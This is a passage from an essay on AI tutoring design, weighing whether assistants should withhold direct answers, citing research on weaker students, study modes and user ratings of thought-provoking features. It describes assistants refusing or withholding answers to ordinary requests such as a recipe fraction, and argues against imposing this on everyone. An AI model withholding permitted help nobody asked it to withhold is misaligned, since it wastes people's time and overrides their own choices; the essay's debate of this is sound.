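When someone needs 7/8 − 1/2 for a recipe and hasn't asked for a lesson, an assistant that answers with a question wastes her time and treats her like a child. She may have sensibly decided not to spend her evening on fractions, and Salomon wanted people to learn to off-load.

Withholding answers can also fail to make students think for themselves. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which users got around the restrictions to get the full answer. A student who wants to copy her homework can open another chatbot, so the students who stay with the restricted assistant may be mostly those who would have practised anyway.

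These are good reasons not to make every assistant refuse. They are weaker when a learner turns on a study mode herself, since she has asked for the questions, or when a teacher chooses a tutor for a lesson meant for practice. An assistant can also encourage a learner to think without refusing her. It can start with guidance and give the answer on request, or mention that this is the fifth such problem it has solved for her this week. Both leave the choice to her. The only evidence that such designs work is still one experiment with borderline results, but that is enough to justify trying them with real students for a term.

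Users may dislike features that make them do more of the thinking. In the experiment with questions before drafting, the people who wrote better briefs rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control and found the work more demanding than the others did. They also spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. A company that tunes its assistant to users' ratings would be tempted to remove the questions, and one that kept them could lose users to a competitor. Schools and employers are better placed to insist on such features, because they often choose the tools that other people use and face many of the consequences when those people can't do the work or check it.
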